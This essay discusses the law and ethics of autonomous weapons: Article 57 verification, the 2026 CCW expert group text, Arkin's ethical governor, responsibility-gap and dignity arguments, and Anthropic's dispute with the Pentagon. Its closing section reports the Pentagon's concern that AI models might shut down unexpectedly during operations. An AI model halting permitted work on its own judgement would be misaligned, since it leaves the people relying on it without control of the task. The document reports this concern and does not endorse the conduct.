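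The ban on targeting people is based on how quickly a person's legal status can change. In sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it and shoot. Governments also disagree on what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat it as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

Limiting the search area and time reduces the risk of a wrong match, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 100 civilian vehicles an hour pass through the search area, and the weapon mistakes one in 1,000 for a launcher. Over three hours, it has about a 26% chance of making at least one wrong match. If the commander halves the area, which also halves the traffic, and allows only one hour, the chance falls to about 5%. It reaches zero only when no civilian vehicles are present, which explains why the ICRC also wants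 civilians and their property to be absent.

The ICRC says most armed forces already use autonomous weapons roughly in this way, against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians. An army would lose little military advantage by accepting the limits there, but much more in the valley, because an enemy can keep its launchers near civilian traffic.

### Sari's reply

Sari summarises the opposing argument in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an article written for the expert group's last session. As the article notes, determining that launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Verification applies to that particular object. If the weapon selects the object after activation, part of the verification can happen only then, inside the machine.

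Sari also doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks, which the ICRC would let machines perform, from legal ones. Software that compares an image with a target profile and requires a score of 0.9 is gathering information and assessing its reliability, both of which Article 57 requires. The article's wording does not reserve these tasks for people, though Sari accepts that it makes people responsible for the result.

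The third objection is that the ICRC's position conflicts with its own commitments. The ICRC insists that attackers must keep gathering information during an attack where feasible, and that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions by themselves. But if the attack begins when an autonomous weapon is activated, the machine has to gather and evaluate that information afterwards. Sari argues that the ICRC's first step, taken literally, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC doesn't.

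One possible answer, from the ICRC, is that if staff establish that every vehicle in a stretch of desert belongs to an enemy rocket brigade, they have in effect verified all of them, and lawfulness does not depend on which one the weapon later selects. This answer works only if the advance evidence covers everything the weapon might hit, so it is convincing for the desert and open sea but weak for a road with mixed traffic.

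The two sides differ less in practice than in principle. Sari holds that, other things being equal, the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target requires human involvement when people can feasibly verify it with more confidence than the machine. The ICRC similarly argues that the law may require an army to choose a different weapon if that would let a person intervene and reduce civilian harm. Sari would allow full delegation only where the machine can verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

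### The ice-cream van

Suppose the commander extends the search into the afternoon. An ice-cream van drives through the valley with a row of large plastic cones on its roof, the recogniser scores it at 0.93, and the weapon destroys it.

For the ICRC, the attack began when the commander activated the weapon, so investigators should examine what the commander knew then. If civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger the weapon, activating it was an indiscriminate attack. For Sari, the commander had correctly established that launchers were lawful targets, but the machine still had to verify that this vehicle was a launcher and did so badly, so investigators should ask whether the system was good enough for the task and whether a person could feasibly have looked at the image. On either view, investigators would need to know how often the weapon mistakes the valley's ordinary traffic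 for launchers.

The ICRC and Sari give different answers if the army had closed the road and the driver went around the barrier. On the ICRC's account, the commander may have complied if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the van when the weapon was activated. On Sari's account, the duty still applied when the van appeared, so it matters whether the weapon could have distinguished the van from a target. Their answers also differ if the recogniser is excellent. The ICRC's proposed treaty would still bar a weapon from the valley if it mistook one van in ten million for a target, while Sari might allow it.

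Sari's account leaves courts with a difficulty. In the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the appeal judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed that the object was contributing to military action. No one had any belief about the ice-cream van, so a court would presumably have to ask instead whether it was reasonable to trust the weapon. The answer would depend on the weapon's test results.

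The opposite mistake, holding fire on a launcher because the weapon identifies it as an ice-cream van, breaks none of these rules. The rule on doubt protects civilians but means that some targets will be missed, and other civilians may be harmed if a missed launcher then fires on a town.

### Three ways to meet the remaining duties

Proportionality raises the same problem of timing, because nobody can judge the harm around a target that the weapon has not yet found. So does the duty to choose the least dangerous of several targets that offer a similar advantage. Sari gives armed forces three options.

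The weapon can send its images to a person and return control to them. An operator who looked carefully would probably recognise the ice-cream van. But handing over control takes time and requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam. The Lieber Institute article calls this "operationally self-defeating". That is fair for a gun with seconds to stop a missile, but too strong for a drone that can circle for another minute. The operator also has to do more than approve whatever appears on the screen.

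An army can instead delegate the judgement to the weapon. This avoids slowing the weapon down, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that current systems can't make the judgements proportionality requires. Software might count the people near a launcher, but someone would still have to decide in advance how much civilian harm each possible military advantage could justify.

The third option is to make the weapon disengage whenever an attack would require a judgement it can't make. This demands the least of the technology but rules out many lawful attacks. Expected damage to civilian property also requires a proportionality assessment, so the weapon couldn't attack a launcher parked beside a barn, and an enemy who knew this would park launchers near civilian buildings. Disengagement also fails if the weapon doesn't detect that a judgement is needed. For example, if the software mislabels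 an ice-cream van alone on a road as a launcher, nothing would trigger disengagement.

An army could combine the options. Near buildings, for example, the weapon could hold fire unless an operator approved the attack. Whenever the link to the operator worked, the army could then attack some of the targets it would otherwise lose.

### Legal reviews of software that changes

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts this review itself and doesn't have to publish it.

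A reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not a particular attack. For the launcher-hunting weapon, the reviewer could examine the sensor, the target profile, the error rates from trials, and what happens when an operator sends an abort. The reviewer could then attach conditions, such as a ban on using the weapon where lorries carry pipes, but couldn't establish that a particular valley has no such lorries, so the commander would still have to check.

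Software makes it harder to decide when a weapon is new. The ICRC says that states must review a weapon again if a change affects how it selects or attacks targets. Retraining the recogniser clearly does, and lowering its confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 should count too, even though no code changes. Reviewing every such change in full would be slow, so a state could instead approve a range of settings, such as thresholds of 0.9 or higher and searches of up to two hours, and require a new review for anything outside it. The evidence would have to cover the whole range.

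If a weapon keeps learning after activation, it may attack using software that no reviewer has examined. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature, because their users can't anticipate what they will do. This argument is strong for weapons that learn during use, but the ICRC's position paper also lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" in general among those likely to be unpredictable. A target recogniser that no longer learns may be hard to explain, but testers can measure how often it fails under given conditions, and it will not change before the attack.

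### The text adopted in September 2026

The expert group in Geneva works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The group adopted its final report by consensus early on 5 September (officially 4 September). The report contains elements for a possible instrument but is not itself a treaty.

The draft that the CCW GGE (2025) produced in December, nine months earlier, was fairly specific about mission parameters. It would have required states to ensure that a weapon could not "significantly" modify those parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. It also called for limits on "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements", so that the people responsible could anticipate and control the effects.

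The qualifier matters because a weapon that lowered its own threshold from 0.90 to 0.88 might not have changed it "significantly". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objected that the related word "significant" in draft text invited "unnecessarily permissive interpretations". On 3 September the chair told delegates that the latest draft used "material" throughout, because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). "Material" is about as open to argument, because it has no numerical definition.

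Mission parameters were still under discussion hours before the adoption. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye understood that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had already authorised. On that understanding, a weapon may choose among launchers within the area and hours a person has set. Türkiye also denied that the text's references to control and human judgement created any new legal standard.

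The chair also clarified the exclusion for weapons whose targets people have chosen. A particular formation of vehicles that an officer picks out counts as a "specific group of targets", but a class such as rocket launchers does not.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes that the July draft still required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. By 3 September, the chair had acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the paragraph's terms as agreed legal language, and had tried to keep the paragraph by adding explanations. The adopted text drops predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It also drops references to design and development and to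 ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch says that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text by insisting on changes.

As the chair later described it, the remaining requirement is that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is a much weaker test. Anyone can understand how an anti-personnel mine works, but that does not make the mine reliable at telling soldiers from children. Testers can check a claim about reliability against a failure rate, but they have no comparable measure of whether people can understand a weapon.

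The deletion also removes a safeguard. Sari argued in the Lieber Institute article that the draft's requirements for predictability and reliability set the threshold for delegating verification to a machine. Existing law still forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, so unreliable weapons did not become lawful in September. But states lost an agreed text that would have specified what their engineers needed to demonstrate.

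The drafts also left the dispute between Sari and the ICRC unresolved. They called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which could mean that a person must perform the assessment or only that a person must be accountable for it. An earlier limit to military objectives by nature had disappeared from the drafts by July, and the ICRC asked governments to restore it.

### The November Review Conference

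The CCW's members had to decide in November what to do with the text. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, 70 of them members of the CCW. Those 70 are about 55% of the membership, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal.

The Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, the legal news service JURIST reports. Members instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. They will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the group has drafted it.

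The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia had taken a similar position at a preparatory meeting in September, where it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

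Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, a looser category than the 76 in September. The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

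The word "elaborate" allows the group to draft detailed rules, and even a non-binding text could influence weapons reviews and military manuals. But the consensus rule still applies, so the states that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can also block a binding protocol in 2028. Meanwhile, each government can choose between the ICRC's and Sari's readings of Article 57 when it instructs its commanders.

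## Whether encoded rules can morally justify a killing

An attack can be lawful and still be morally wrong, so agreement on how to read Article 57 would not settle whether people should let a weapon kill by following rules they wrote in advance. One worry is that the weapon isn't reliable enough. Another is that even a perfectly reliable weapon would lack something that a justified killing requires, such as an understanding of what it means to take a life. Better sensors and more testing could remove the first worry but not the second.

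### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin thinks encoded rules could make machines obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A machine feels no fear or anger, can process more sensor data than a person, and can follow more cautious rules about civilian harm. Arkin uses "autonomy" to mean only that people delegate a decision to a machine they have already programmed, within a mission they have given it, and not that the machine chooses its own purposes.

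In 2009 Arkin and two colleagues at Georgia Tech described a prototype of his "ethical governor", which the US Army had helped to fund. The governor is a program between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. People load it with prohibitions, such as a ban on hitting hospitals, and obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. It then handles each proposed attack in five steps:

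1. It compares the certainty that the target is genuine with a threshold that people set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, it blocks the attack, and the robot may move to get a better look.
2. It checks every active prohibition and blocks the attack if it would break one.
3. It checks the obligations and blocks the attack if none of them requires it.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to others.
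5. It checks a table for how much harm a target of that importance can justify, and permits the attack if the expected harm is within that limit.

The prototype's table rates a target's importance from 1 to 5. A target rated 1 justifies no harm to others, while a target rated 5 justifies even a high level of harm. The researchers made up these values for the demonstration.

They tested the governor on a simulated drone whose main software tried to attack every enemy it recognised:

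| Check | Enemy troops at a funeral | Enemy convoy near a hospital and flats |
|---|---|---|
| Certain enough of the target | Yes | Yes |
| Breaks a prohibition | Yes, the cemetery is a protected cultural site | No |
| An order requires the attack | Not reached | Yes |
| Acceptable release point | Not reached | Found, though people in a nearby taxi might die |
| Result | Blocked | Permitted |

The demonstration shows that encoded rules can stop an attack proposed by other software. But the simulator gave the governor correct facts, so the result doesn't show that a real weapon would break the law less often than soldiers do. Arkin's team called accurate target recognition a major assumption of the research. The rule protecting the cemetery would not have stopped the attack if the map had left the cemetery out, as the target record at Minab left out the school.

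The people in the taxi were at risk because someone had decided that a target of importance 2 was worth a low level of civilian harm. The governor applied that judgement consistently, but it was still a human judgement, as any firing threshold is. It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever used the work. Arkin told Hyman, a science writer, that researchers hand in such a project and "get little or no feedback".

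### Whether people can write morality down as rules

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that technical progress could not remove every objection to such weapons. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a post on John Danaher's philosophy blog, sets out one of their arguments:

1. A weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of rules.
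2. People cannot reduce it to such a list.
3. Therefore, a weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

This becomes an objection to autonomous weapons if whoever decides to kill must be able to exercise moral judgement, as the just war tradition holds.

The second premise draws on John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will eventually seem wrong in some case. For example, applying the governor's rule about cemeteries would seem wrong if an enemy mortar crew were firing on a village from among the graves. The programmers could add an exception, but then they would need another rule for when mourners are present, and another for when the mourners are the crew's hostages. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that good moral judgement doesn't rely on general principles at all.

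Danaher's main reply, which is to the first premise, is that engineers can train a machine on examples of good judgements instead of writing the rules. This reply is stronger now than in 2015, because language models can answer moral questions about situations for which nobody wrote a rule. But an officer could read the governor's rules before a mission, whereas the only way to check a learned judgement is to test it on many cases. Even the best model in the WARBENCH tests sometimes broke the law.

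The second premise may be true of morality as a whole but matter little for a particular weapon. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) points out that these machines work within narrow limits and "inherit their goals from us". A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles needs to make few moral distinctions, while a drone that hunts individuals in a town would need to make many.

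Danaher also asks readers to compare a soldier who chooses the wrong target 20% of the time with a weapon that does so 5% of the time. In 1,000 attacks, the soldier would make 150 more wrongful attacks than the weapon. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that machines may make fewer mistakes about facts and in carrying out decisions. To prefer the soldier, they need an objection that doesn't depend on the number of mistakes.

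### Acting for the right reasons

Their second argument supplies one:

1. Whoever kills in war should do so for the right reasons, such as the threat that the target poses.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such states.
4. Therefore, something is wrong with their killings even if every target is legitimate.

To support the first premise, they imagine a racist who joins an army fighting a just war because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. He follows the rules and kills only legitimate targets, but most people would still object to sending him. They compare an autonomous weapon to a soldier who does the right thing without appreciating why it is right.

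The example also suggests the reply that a machine would at least not hate anyone. Purves and Jenkins, two of the original authors, make this point in a later paper with Skerker, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They say that the argument "cuts both ways", because a weapon that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from bad motives, concern about motives would favour the machine. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon incapable of bad motives is preferable even to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for good ones. On this view, concern about motives would favour human soldiers only in an idealised army.

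Soldiers also act on rules, as the Patriot lieutenant did when firing on the Tornado. Wanting to protect the Patriot crew was a good reason to fire, but it did not make the classification of the aircraft correct.

Ordinary weapons have no motives or beliefs either, and nobody objects to an artillery shell on that ground, because the gunner has them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, chooses whom to kill. They accept the awkward consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, but they add that saving the children could outweigh it. Since they don't ask for an absolute ban, a weapon's reliability would still decide many cases on their view.

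### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It might do this because it has calculated that guarding them would cost too much. Sparrow asks who should stand trial for the war crime and finds a problem with each candidate:

- The programmers may have warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong people, and they cannot predict or control a machine that learns from its own experience.
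- The commander accepts the risk of a mistake, as with artillery, but it becomes less fair to blame the commander as the machine makes more of its own choices.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow argues that using an autonomous weapon treats the enemy "like vermin" if nobody can accept responsibility for the deaths it causes. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who can make decisions that their commanders don't fully control but are too young to be fully responsible for those decisions.

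This argument applies to fewer weapons than people often assume. Sparrow's aircraft forms and revises its own aims. He says that existing "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. The argument would therefore not cover a Harpy or a weapon whose recogniser is frozen before launch. An AI agent free to plan its own attacks would be much closer to Sparrow's case.

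Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, denies that there is a responsibility gap, because a weapon either is a moral agent or isn't. If it is an agent, it bears responsibility itself, and people might wrong it by reprogramming it or making it fight. Otherwise, responsibility falls on the people who built and used it, to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have acted otherwise. Harm that nobody could have foreseen is an accident, like an unforeseeable failure of any other equipment.

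Robillard compares the weapon's software to an office full of workers who follow the same procedures, and thinks it makes no moral difference whether people or computers carry them out. He attributes the decision to kill to the weapon's designers and users, so the question is whether they were justified in making it. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) similarly describes these weapons as carrying out their programmers' targeting decisions. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Robillard uses the same reasoning against Purves, Jenkins and Strawser. He thinks it is incoherent to claim that a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them.

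The argument's weak point is its claim that a machine either is an agent or is not. Children become responsible gradually, and machines might too. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) give a reply that holds even if agency comes in degrees. They accept that sometimes nobody is fully responsible for a killing, as when two ten-year-olds murdered the British toddler James Bulger in 1993 and their parents could not have foreseen it. But when Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, arms children and sends them to kill, they see no such gap, because Kony and the adults who help him are responsible. Anyone who gives a dangerous task to a person or machine not quite competent to do it is answerable for the result.

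It can still be hard to identify who was at fault. A reader of Robillard's post objected that when a learning system chooses a target, so many people have contributed that investigators may be unable to divide the responsibility among them. The same problem can arise without an autonomous weapon, as in the Minab strike, which also involved many people. Sparrow holds that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. The families in Minab are still waiting for that answer because of secrecy, not because a machine acted independently.

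Sparrow also noted in 2007 that decision-support systems raise a version of the problem. He described software that marks aircraft on a pilot's display as friends or enemies, and asked whether the pilot is responsible if the software is wrong. The Patriot's operators faced much the same problem in 2003.

### What a designer can know years before an attack

On Robillard's view, designers are to blame only for what they should have known, so their blame depends on how much they can foresee. Suppose an engineer finishes software that recognises launchers five years before an army uses it in a valley. She can know how often it made mistakes in tests, which weather blinds its camera, and which vehicles were missing from its training pictures, but not whether the valley has a pipe factory or whether a particular launcher's crew will be trying to surrender.

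She also can't know whether the army will be fighting a just war. Simpson and Müller explain that some philosophers think soldiers defending a just cause are not legitimate targets, even though the law allows the enemy to attack them. If this view is right, the recogniser could identify every launcher perfectly and still select only people whom it would be wrong to kill, and an engineer can't write a rule to prevent that.

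The engineer can therefore justify in advance only the conditional claim that the weapon is acceptable if the commander has good grounds for the attack, few vehicles in the area resemble launchers, and someone can abort. The commander has to establish that these conditions hold. The engineer may never think of lorries carrying pipes, but she should expect that something she hasn't thought of will resemble a launcher, so she has reason to include limits and an abort command even when every test has gone well.

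Simpson and Müller use a bridge to show how people can share this responsibility. In their example, a public authority sets the bridge's "tolerance level", or how reliable it must be, and engineers build it to that standard. If someone drives a seven-ton truck over a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is responsible for the collapse. The engineers are responsible if it collapses because they put too much sand in the concrete. If the bridge falls after rain so heavy that it comes only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the extra money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere.

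Their scheme gives each person a definite duty, but a rare event becomes much more likely over a long period. If the bridge is meant to last 100 years, the chance of at least one such rainfall is

1 − (299/300)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 28%.

If regulators accept one wrongful attack in 10,000, an army that makes 10,000 attacks has about a 63% chance of making at least one wrongful attack. The regulators can't call a resulting death unforeseeable. They have to defend the standard they chose, which they can do only if they know the weapon's error rate.

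### Who bears the risk

Simpson and Müller think an army may use an autonomous weapon that sometimes kills civilians if the weapon meets two conditions. It must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as is technically feasible.

They don't defend this by adding up lives, because a policy can save lives overall and still be unfair. In their example, partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 will die. Three policies would lower that number:

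| Policy | Risk after the change | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protect most people at others' expense | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people and 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Halve some people's risk and remove the rest | 1 in 1 million for 10 million people and none for the other 10 million | 10 |

Protecting most people at others' expense saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can avoid this unfairness. In their view, replacing an all-human force with these weapons removes the danger to the army's own soldiers and reduces the danger to enemy civilians. The soldiers gain more, but nobody is worse off.

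An encoding error can undo this defence. Suppose 10,000 drivers use the roads in a war zone and soldiers would mistakenly kill 10 of them, with every driver at equal risk. An autonomous weapon often mistakes pipe lorries for launchers but almost never makes that mistake with ordinary vehicles, so it kills five of the 100 pipe-lorry drivers and one of the other 9,900 drivers. Total deaths fall from 10 to six, but a pipe-lorry driver's risk rises fiftyfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. Simpson and Müller's reasoning would rule out the weapon for that area, but a test that reported only average errors would make it look like an improvement.

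The number of attacks matters too. At Danaher's error rates, 20 out of 100 attacks by soldiers would be wrongful. If the weapon is so cheap and safe for its owners that they make 500 attacks instead, 25 would be wrongful, even though its error rate is a quarter of the soldiers'. Whether real weapons reduce the risk to civilians therefore depends on how armies use them as well as how well they recognise targets, and armies haven't published the figures needed to work this out.

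### Dignity

Another objection is that being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity. Sparrow developed a version of this objection in *Robots and Respect*, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel. On this view, even in war an attacker must relate to the enemy as a person and recognise what makes that person a legitimate target. Sparrow thinks that when an autonomous weapon selects someone, in a sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

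Skerker and colleagues reply that a weapon can't come between the person who launches it and the person it kills unless it is a moral agent, in which case it could recognise the enemy as a person. They also reject Sparrow's claim that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves. Weapons that people consider evil in themselves, such as poison gas, cause needless suffering, but an autonomous weapon need not hurt its victims any more than a soldier's missile would. If it spares more civilians, using it may even show them more respect. The philosopher MacIntosh also defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they inherently violate dignity. Sparrow accepts that the case against these weapons is weaker than some critics have claimed but thinks it is strong enough to support a ban.

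Skerker and colleagues offer a different explanation of why many people find robots killing people grotesque. They suggest that soldiers on both sides accept something like a contract, in which they give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand the value of a human life and choose whether to take it. A machine has no life plans and no sense that it will die, so it doesn't qualify, and a commander can't transfer the right to attack to it.

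This argument explains the aversion better than it justifies a ban. It is not intended to convince people who reject the idea that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill. Real soldiers might also agree to different terms, for instance if a machine were more likely than a frightened opponent to recognise their surrender. Civilians never gave up their right not to be attacked, so the contract gives them no reason to prefer a human attacker who is more likely to hit them by mistake.

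### Orders to soldiers and settings for machines

Armies already depend on decisions that commanders make in advance. Under the doctrine of mission command, a commander states what an operation should achieve, sets constraints and an acceptable level of risk, and trusts subordinates to make the local decisions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) proposes extending this doctrine to machines. It argues that the more familiar idea of "meaningful human control" assumes a person will manage each machine too closely.

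Mission command is a fair reply to the view that a person must approve every shot, since a commander who sends out a patrol doesn't approve every shot either. But a commander also explains the purpose of an operation, so that subordinates can act sensibly when circumstances change. A lieutenant ordered to destroy launchers would ignore an ice-cream van, even if the cones on it were shaped like rocket tubes. A weapon given only a target profile and a threshold has no information about the operation's purpose, so it can't make that judgment. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, judging that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

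A subordinate who understands the purpose can still be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

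Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have helped, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to tell which. His case is poor evidence that human judgement prevents mistakes, because his judgement failed even with several sources of information. It is better evidence about responsibility, because he knew what he had decided and could answer for it at once.

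He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them. It is reasonable to think these settings are less confusing than a city street, but the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns show that aircraft can be hard to identify too.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the argument about reliability became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and its supplier Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the background from a court opinion. Anthropic's terms for national security customers banned using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,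 three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This objection was about AI's present performance, so it could lapse if AI improved. It didn't depend on a machine's lack of moral reasons or on the dignity of its victims.

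The ban also allowed Claude to support human decisions, as it reportedly did during the strikes on Iran. Olson (2026) notes in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude only hours before the strikes.

The Pentagon also raised concerns about reliability. Hegseth warned that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, and the appeals court took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Anthropic worried that a weapon would attack when it shouldn't, while Hegseth worried that a system would stop when the military needed it. Both dangers could be real, but neither statement included a failure rate that would help compare them. Hegseth and Trump also accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, which Anthropic denied.

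The "any lawful use" standard leaves the moral question open because it defers to the law, and lawyers still disagree about how much judgement people may fix in advance. One can reasonably argue that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its armed forces fight. But a supplier may know more than its customer about how its software fails, and if Robillard is right that designers share responsibility for foreseeable harm, the supplier has a moral reason to refuse uses it considers unsafe.

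Courts have reached different results under different laws on how the government may treat such a supplier. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of Hegseth's two designations as unlawful retaliation. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found no meaningful threat to national security from the company's products. Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

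On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude in its systems was a national security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That request appears to be the latest public step. The Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude from its systems unless the court reverses the ruling.
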